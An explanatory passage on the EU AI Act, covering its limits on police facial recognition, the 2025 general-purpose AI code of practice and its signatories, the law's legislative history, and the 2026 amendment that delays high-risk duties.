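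The EU AI Act normally bars police from comparing people's faces with a list as they walk through a railway station. It allows exceptions, including searches for suspects in serious crimes, and INNOQ's *Prohibited AI Practices* gives the threshold for these crimes as at least four years in prison. The Act does not ban searching recorded footage afterwards, and it exempts systems used only for national security. An intelligence agency in Europe could therefore do much of what Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon do with Claude, unless another law prevented it.

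Loss of control comes under the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which have applied since 2 August 2025. On 10 July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers of these models can follow to show that they comply. Under its safety chapter, developers of the most powerful models should assess and reduce four risks: loss of control, harmful manipulation, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Harmful manipulation here mainly means influencing large populations or important decision-makers, so deceiving an individual consumer would hardly count. Bareis and colleagues note that Bengio chaired one of the groups that drafted the code, and see his appointment as a sign that fears of extinction are shaping policy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to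 sign. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2026.

The history of the EU's AI Act is some evidence against the claim that concern about loss of control distracts legislators from surveillance and manipulation. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no separate rules for general-purpose models. *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), a text from the University of Oviedo, says that the final law contained more bans than the proposal, and credits campaign groups, including AlgorithmWatch, with an important part in safeguarding fundamental rights. Legislators therefore added protection against surveillance and manipulation in the same negotiations in which they added rules for the most powerful models.

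More recent changes are less encouraging for people who put present harms first. The National Law Review reported that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. These duties cover many uses of AI by police, border authorities and employers. The amendment also bans AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material from 2 December 2026. The delay was mainly due to late technical standards and industry complaints about cost, and had little to do with fear of extinction.
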